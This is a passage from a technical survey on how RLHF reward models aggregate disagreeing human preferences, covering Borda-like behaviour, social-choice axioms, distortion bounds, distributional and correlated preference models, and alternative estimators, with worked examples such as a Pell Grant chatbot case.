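Under some conditions, the votes give the same order as mean utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues call the difference between a response's utility in a given context and its mean utility the residual. If the residuals are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and small differences between them are possible, the fitted scores rank responses by mean utility. This is because, of any two responses, the one with the higher mean wins more than half of their comparisons and does at least as well as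 the other against every third response. Normal noise of equal spread meets these conditions, so pooling preserves the ranking by mean utility if Case V is true. The Pell Grant case badly violates the same-distribution condition, because mentioning the grant has residuals of −2.2 for most users and +8.8 for the rest, while leaving it out has a residual of zero for everyone.

No other method of analysis can fix this in general. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, half the annotators value b at 3 and half at −1, for a mean of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for a mean of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b. Any deterministic method that uses only the votes must give the same answer for both populations, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them, however many votes there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore warn developers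 not to treat learned rewards as expected utilities. They propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of utilities for each response, mainly to detect hidden context.

### Reasons to vote insincerely

When a reward model acts as a voting rule, annotators may gain by misreporting their preferences, a well-known weakness of Borda count. In the 60/40 example, the majority could get its favorite, a, by misreporting only one pair and voting for c over b. Option b leads a by 0.2 wins, and each 1% of annotators who switch their vote takes 0.01 wins from b, so a would win if slightly more than a third of its supporters switched.

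Noothigattu and colleagues proved that Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry both satisfy monotonicity, which makes this tactic dependable. Monotonicity means that an extra vote for one option over another can only raise the first and lower the second, relative to every other option. The paper presents this as an incentive to take part, because a sincere vote for a over b never hurts a. By the same theorem, an insincere vote for c over b never helps b against a. Paid annotators who see random pairs may have little reason to vote insincerely, but customers whose feedback shapes a product they use, as in the Pell Grant example, have more.

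### Which standards of fairness the fits meet

Social choice theory studies voting and other ways of combining preferences, and judges them by general conditions called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) argues that this approach suits AI alignment better than maximum likelihood does. Maximum likelihood makes sense if people are making noisy estimates of one underlying truth, but people can legitimately differ in their values.

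Besides monotonicity, Noothigattu and colleagues tested three axioms on maximum-likelihood fits, including Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency. The fits satisfy Pareto efficiency, which roughly requires that b not score higher than a if everyone prefers a to b. They fail pairwise majority consistency, which requires the scores to follow the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a consistent ranking, and the 60/40 example is one such failure. When the researchers drew random vote shares for three options, always with consistent majorities, Thurstone–Mosteller departed from the majority ranking in 17.8% of cases and Bradley–Terry in 16.6%. Switching from one noise distribution to the other would therefore do little to make the scores follow the majority.

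The fits also fail separability, so when developers merge two datasets that each score a above c, the merged fit can score c above a. For example, a might beat c by 6 votes to 4 in both datasets, while c beats b by 100 to 1 in the first and b beats a by 100 to 1 in the second. The merged fit puts c far above a, because the two lopsided results together outweigh the direct comparison. Noothigattu and colleagues consider this behavior perfectly sensible. This seems right, since the lopsided results rest on about 200 votes and the direct comparison on only 20.

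Their Pareto result depends on each response having its own free score. Ge and colleagues studied rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and showed that minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss can then rank b above a even though every annotator prefers a. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain how this can happen with a one-annotator example, retold here with detail and accuracy as the two features. The annotator cares mostly about accuracy and slightly about detail. Response a is much more detailed than b and equally accurate, while c is slightly more accurate than b and slightly less detailed. The annotator ranks them a, c, b. If the total size of the weights is limited, the loss is lowest with nearly all the weight on detail, because this separates a from the other two. The model then scores b above c.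 When annotators disagree, no explicit limit is needed, because large weights greatly increase the loss from dissenting votes.

Hollender and Kraiczy found that Pareto failures remain possible with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks of any fixed width with bounded weights. For weighted sums, they could rule these failures out by assuming that comparisons are spread evenly over all directions in the feature space, though majority consistency could still fail. These are all worst-case results, so they give little indication of how often a large reward model overrides a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy also note that unanimity becomes rarer as the number of raters grows, and they apply their results mainly to cases where a handful of written principles act as the voters. Using real data with separate labels for each annotator,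 Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, changed the training objective and reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by 16% compared with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

A single score per response cannot represent some disagreements. Suppose three equal groups of annotators rank three responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Two thirds of annotators then prefer 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Every response has the same number of wins, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same score, just as it would if every annotator were indifferent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these proportions to split a reward model's excess loss into two parts. One part comes from internal features too coarse to tell certain responses apart. The other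 comes from forcing cyclic preferences onto one scale, and finer features can increase it by exposing more cycles.

In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. Finer features can reproduce any scores that coarser ones allow, so they should not worsen the best achievable fit. The intermediate optimum therefore probably reflects limited data or imperfect training. The cyclic part of the loss remains even with perfect features and unlimited votes.

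### How much welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much worse off people are, which axioms do not. Its measure, distortion, is the highest average utility a system could have achieved divided by the average utility it does achieve, in the worst case over all populations. The paper assumes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where a larger β means more decisive choices. This noise is helpful because users who choose inconsistently reveal that their preference is weak. If users were perfectly consistent, Borda count would have infinite distortion.

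Even so, some loss is unavoidable. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see where the loss comes from, suppose 9% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91% value everything except a at 0.04 and a at 0. Response a then wins almost exactly half its comparisons with every rival, although its average utility is about two and a half times theirs. The logistic curve is steep near zero and flat further out. Many faint preferences therefore move the vote share as much as a few strong ones that add up to far more utility.

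RLHF does worse than this minimum. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the bound above, which is 6.4 for β = 5. These figures apply when there is no limit on how far training can move the system from the original model. Developers usually keep the system close to that model, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In an example by Gölz and colleagues, most comparisons involve a popular response that the original model almost never produces. The reward model fits those comparisons and, as a result, fits the other two responses poorly, so the system chooses the wrong one of the two.

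Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative that doesn't use scores. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, and its distortion is the lowest possible in both settings. In the 60/40 example, it would always produce response a.

### Whether to aim for mean utility

Much of this criticism uses mean utility as the standard, which requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and their choices don't reveal that. If the low-income students gained 1 unit from the grant information instead of 10, they would vote the same way, but the mean would fall from +1.2 to −0.6. The case for mentioning the grant therefore depends on a judgment that the votes don't provide, which is that losing college aid is much worse than reading an irrelevant paragraph. Few people would dispute that, but the equivalent judgment about political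 or religious content would be much more contentious. Gölz and colleagues put everyone's utilities between 0 and 1, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because averaging still treats one person's 0.5 as equal to another's.

Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Borda count gives such people no more influence than anyone else with the same ranking. Some designers have chosen it for a public decision. For example, Noothigattu and colleagues describe a food-rescue nonprofit whose system fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each stakeholder and then combined the predictions by Borda count. Developers of reward models, however, usually get Borda count as a by-product of a loss they chose for other reasons.

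Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the same pairwise vote shares are enough to compute a different rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of rivals they beat by majority minus the number they lose to. It would rank option a first in the 60/40 example. The shares are not enough for rules that depend on whole rankings, such as counting first choices. A drawback of Copeland's rule is that it treats a 51% majority the same as a 99% majority.

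Borda count, Copeland's rule and Nash learning would all leave out the Pell Grant, because four users in five vote against it. If the reward model received each student's family income, it could score the information separately for the two groups, and the chatbot could mention the grant only to students who might qualify.

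## Can a richer choice model recover the disagreement?

Suppose annotators split evenly between two responses. They may all be indifferent and pick at random, or half may strongly prefer one response and half the other. In the first case either response is fine, while in the second each one disappoints half of the users. The proportion is 50% in both cases, so a table of pairwise proportions can't distinguish them.

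Uneven splits are just as ambiguous. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people, judgments that a forced choice hides, or both. If 60% of annotators choose response A, it may be that 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. Or it may be that 20% prefer A and the other 80% see no difference and split evenly. Letting annotators mark ties would distinguish the two cases. Without that option, a developer has to supplement the pairwise proportions with either an assumption about how tastes are distributed or another kind of data.

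### A distribution of utilities for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed for detecting hidden context, adds an assumption. In its mean-and-variance version, each response's utilities follow a normal distribution, and the network returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single score. When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

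−log Φ((μa − μb) / √(σa² + σb²))

This is Thurstone's Case III, solved for the proportion. A network now computes the scale values and discriminal dispersions from the prompt and response, so it can estimate them for responses that nobody has compared.

The network learns each response's standard deviation from how its win rate varies across opponents. If response a's mean is 1 unit above response b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, a should win 92% of the time. If a's standard deviation is 3 instead, it should win only 63%. A response that wins a modest majority against weak opponents and still wins fairly often against strong ones gets a large standard deviation. This is supposed to represent hidden context, not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as votes accumulate.

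A second, categorical version replaces each response's normal curve with a probability for each of ten evenly spaced utility values, so it can represent two opposed camps by putting probability at both ends.

The researchers measure hidden context across a dataset with r², the share of the variation in utility that the prompt and response explain. They divide the variance of the responses' mean utilities by the sum of that variance and the average variance within a response. A value of 1 would mean that hidden context has no effect.

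### The 2023 experiment on helpfulness and harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, a dataset with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Most prompts in the harmlessness set were attempts to elicit bad behavior, so the prompts revealed which standard applied. To remove this cue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The mean-and-variance version of the method detected the resulting conflict without being told about it. Its r² was 0.89 with helpfulness labels and 0.77 with harmlessness labels, but 0.53 when the two were mixed.

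They also collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The table shows how often each reward model scored the harmful one higher, and how often it agreed with human helpfulness labels on ordinary prompts.

| Reward model and labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
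|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, mixed | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, mixed | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, mixed, low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mixed | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, mixed, low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Both new versions did slightly worse than the standard model on the jailbreak pairs, so learning a distribution did not help by itself. The whole improvement came from risk aversion, which meant scoring each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution. For a normal distribution, this quantile is μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 would score −1.33, below a refusal with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, which would score −0.20.

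This rule penalizes any divisive response, whether or not it is harmful. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has a utility of −1 for most students and 10 for the rest. The 0.01 quantile of utility is therefore −1 for mentioning the grant and 0 for leaving it out, so a risk-averse chatbot would leave it out too, even if it had learned the distribution perfectly.

### Correlated tastes

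Distributional preference learning also makes Case III's assumption that reactions to two responses are uncorrelated. But someone who likes one concise answer will probably like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) asked whether choices can reveal such correlations. They modeled an annotator's utilities for all the responses as jointly normal, so that any two may be correlated. They proved that with three or more responses, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise proportions.

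If all the means are equal, every pair splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. When the means differ, each proportion gives us only the ratio of the mean difference to the standard deviation of the utility difference. We can therefore move the means slightly and change the correlations to keep every ratio the same. Thurstone's count of unknowns had already suggested this ambiguity.

Choices among three responses can reveal how their utilities are correlated. Suppose A, B and C have equal means and equal variances. If their utilities are independent, each is the favorite of a third of annotators. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9 and C is independent of both, C is the favorite of 45%, and A and B of 27.5% each. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three and pairwise proportions together determine all the means and correlations, once the analyst fixes the origin and unit of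 the utility scale and removes any variation shared by all the utilities. The result assumes that the utilities are normally distributed. Their method needs a number of observations that grows roughly with the square of the number of items, and they showed that this growth is unavoidable.

On real data, the gains were small. The researchers gave each model a person's ranking of four items and had it predict that person's choice between two others. On a sushi dataset in which everyone ranked the same items, the correlated model trained on best-of-three choices was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for the logit model, which assumes IIA. On jokes both scored 61%, and on film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens they were nearly always tied. When trained only on pairs, the correlated model did worse than logit on almost every dataset. The researchers attribute the small gain over logit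 to strong average effects, meaning some items are more popular than others.

Correlations mattered more when the task was to choose a menu. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the logit model picked two kinds of tuna. The best-of-three model replaced one of them with sea urchin, which is divisive but appeals to people who care less for tuna. More people in the test group found their favorite on that menu.

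### Aiming only for the mean

A developer who wants only the order of mean utilities may not need to learn the spreads or correlations. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes each annotator by a list of weights on features of a response. If the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, standard fitting recovers a weighted average of these lists. Each annotator's share of that average is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the annotator's probability of choosing the first response in a pair. Since p(1 − p) is 0.25 for someone who is torn and about 0.01 for someone who is 99% sure, annotators with decided preferences count for less.

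In the formula from Aouad and colleagues, once an annotator's preferences are strong, doubling their strength roughly halves the annotator's share, so the annotator's total influence levels off instead of falling to zero. Aouad and colleagues make the stronger claim that standard fitting ignores the most decided annotators altogether.

The sign estimator replaces the logistic loss (cross-entropy) with a classification loss, which counts only whether the higher-scoring response won each vote. The best scores agree with the most votes. Ranking responses by mean utility gives this order if tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every annotator whose preference for a over b is some amount above average, another's is the same amount below average. The response with the higher mean utility in each pair then wins a majority of the votes.

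In the earlier 60/40 example, 60% of annotators rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. With 100 votes on each pair, the order a, b, c matches 220 votes, while the Bradley–Terry order b, a, c matches 200. The sign estimator therefore ranks a first.

The estimator still fails on the Pell Grant example because tastes there are far from symmetric. It favors what four in five users prefer, which is not to read about the grant. It also fails on an example that Aouad and colleagues use against standard fitting, in which 70% of users gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose at least 3. The option's mean utility is negative, but it wins 51% to 53% of the noisy votes, and both the estimator and standard fitting favor it. A cycle among majority preferences would show that symmetry fails, since mean utilities cannot form a cycle, but there is no cycle here.

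The researchers tested the estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one response to another. The researchers fitted weights to these probabilities and treated the weights as the truth. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° with standard fitting to 41° with the sign estimator. Disagreement with the true average about which response was better fell from 12% to 8%. The researchers did not make the personas' tastes symmetric, so the method can tolerate some asymmetry. But the personas' preference probabilities differed by only about 10 percentage points on a typical pair, much less than those of the two groups of students in the Pell Grant example.

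The new loss is harder to minimize because small changes in the scores usually leave the number of agreements unchanged. The researchers use a smooth approximation that they gradually sharpen during training. Their error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many votes.

### Response times

Response times could help separate indifference from conflict. In a drift-diffusion model, a standard account of simple decisions in psychology, evidence builds up at a rate set by the utility difference, with random fluctuations, until it reaches the threshold for one option. Strong preferences produce fast choices, so a 50–50 split suggests indifference if people choose slowly, but two groups with strong opposing preferences if they choose quickly.

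Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use a version in which the utility difference equals half the average vote divided by the average time, with votes coded as +1 and −1. The formula holds for people who share preferences. If we apply it to everyone in the Pell Grant example at once, it gives about −0.44, although the true mean is +1.2. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) derives an unbiased estimator of the mean for pooled, anonymous annotators, which can't be done from votes alone. The estimator uses speed to compare the strength of different people's preferences. That is reasonable only if people with equally strong preferences answer equally fast, and when they compare AI responses, some of the time goes into reading.

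Sun and colleagues use response times to adapt a reward model to a new annotator. The network receives a few of that person's choices as part of its input and predicts the next one without retraining. They prove that a simple one-layer network can remain wrong about some new annotators no matter how many of their choices it receives, and that adding response times fixes this. The failure comes from the network, because ordinary logistic regression could recover one person's weights from enough varied comparisons.

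In simulations with unfamiliar kinds of annotator, using response times raised accuracy from 78.3% to 89.1% for the simple network and from 69.4% to 87.5% for GPT-2. For familiar kinds, it lowered accuracy slightly. In a real dataset of 42 people choosing between foods, GPT-2's accuracy on new participants rose from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 example choices.

### Quality labels and preference strength

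Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, return to Case III with learned standard deviations. Votes still don't determine the scale's zero point or unit, so a standard deviation of 2 has no meaning on its own. They add two labels per response, called anchors, which record whether the response meets a low standard of quality and whether it meets a high one.

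These low and high standards are set at 0 and 1 on the utility scale. If 84% of judgments place a response above the low standard and 50% place it above the high one, its mean utility is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, which has several annotators per pair, reached 71.7% accuracy on RewardBench with Bradley–Terry, 73.2% with learned spreads but no anchors, and between 78.4% and 82.1% with anchors. Fang and colleagues' proof requires the anchor labels and the votes to reflect the same distribution of utilities, but the labels came from another reward model or from AI judges, not from the MultiPref annotators. The higher accuracy may therefore come more from the information about quality in the anchor labels than from better estimates of human disagreement.

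Noise may also vary from prompt to prompt, for instance because some requests are unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, give each prompt its own noise scale. Votes alone cannot determine this scale, so the method also needs annotators to rate the strength of each preference. It converts each rating into a margin in reward units, subtracts the margin from the reward difference, and divides the result by the scale.

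The researchers proved that known margins determine the scale only if no set of fixed values for the responses could produce them. Margins of 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C don't determine the scale, because values of 2, 1 and 0 would produce them. If the margin for A over C is 3, no fixed values could produce all three margins, and the scale is determined. Most prompts in their data had only one pair of responses, so they trained a network to predict the scale from the prompt.

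With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best version of the method won 68.00% and 65.31% of comparisons against ordinary direct preference optimization on two sets of prompts, as scored by a separate reward model. With a constant scale, it won 62.00% and 56.56%. The learned scale evidently helped training, but Khorasani and colleagues caution that it may reflect task difficulty or errors in their auxiliary models as well as annotator noise.

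### Offering several responses

The system in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) offers k responses and lets the user pick a favorite, so it doesn't need to estimate the disagreement in such detail. Cai and Zheng proved that the best win rate a system can guarantee against any rival offering one response is k/(k + 1), which is 50% for one response, 67% for two and 80% for four.

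Their construction uses a game in which k + 1 players each submit one response and the user's favorite wins. If all players draw from the same distribution, each wins with probability 1/(k + 1). At an equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another response, so the probability that a user prefers any single rival to all k samples from that distribution is at most 1/(k + 1). No system can guarantee a lower probability, because if users rank a vast number of responses in random orders, a new response beats all k offered responses for one user in k + 1.

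The method needs users who are willing to compare responses, and a model whose samples differ. Nash learning from human feedback is optimal when the system offers one response, but its samples may not differ. In the 60/40 example it produces response a every time, so a second sample adds nothing for the 40% who rank a last, whereas offering both a and b would give everyone their first choice. In the Pell Grant example, the developer would not need to know the family's income, because the student could pick the answer that mentions the grant. However, if only a fifth of users favor an answer, Cai and Zheng's guarantee allows a system to omit it every time unless the system offers five or more responses.
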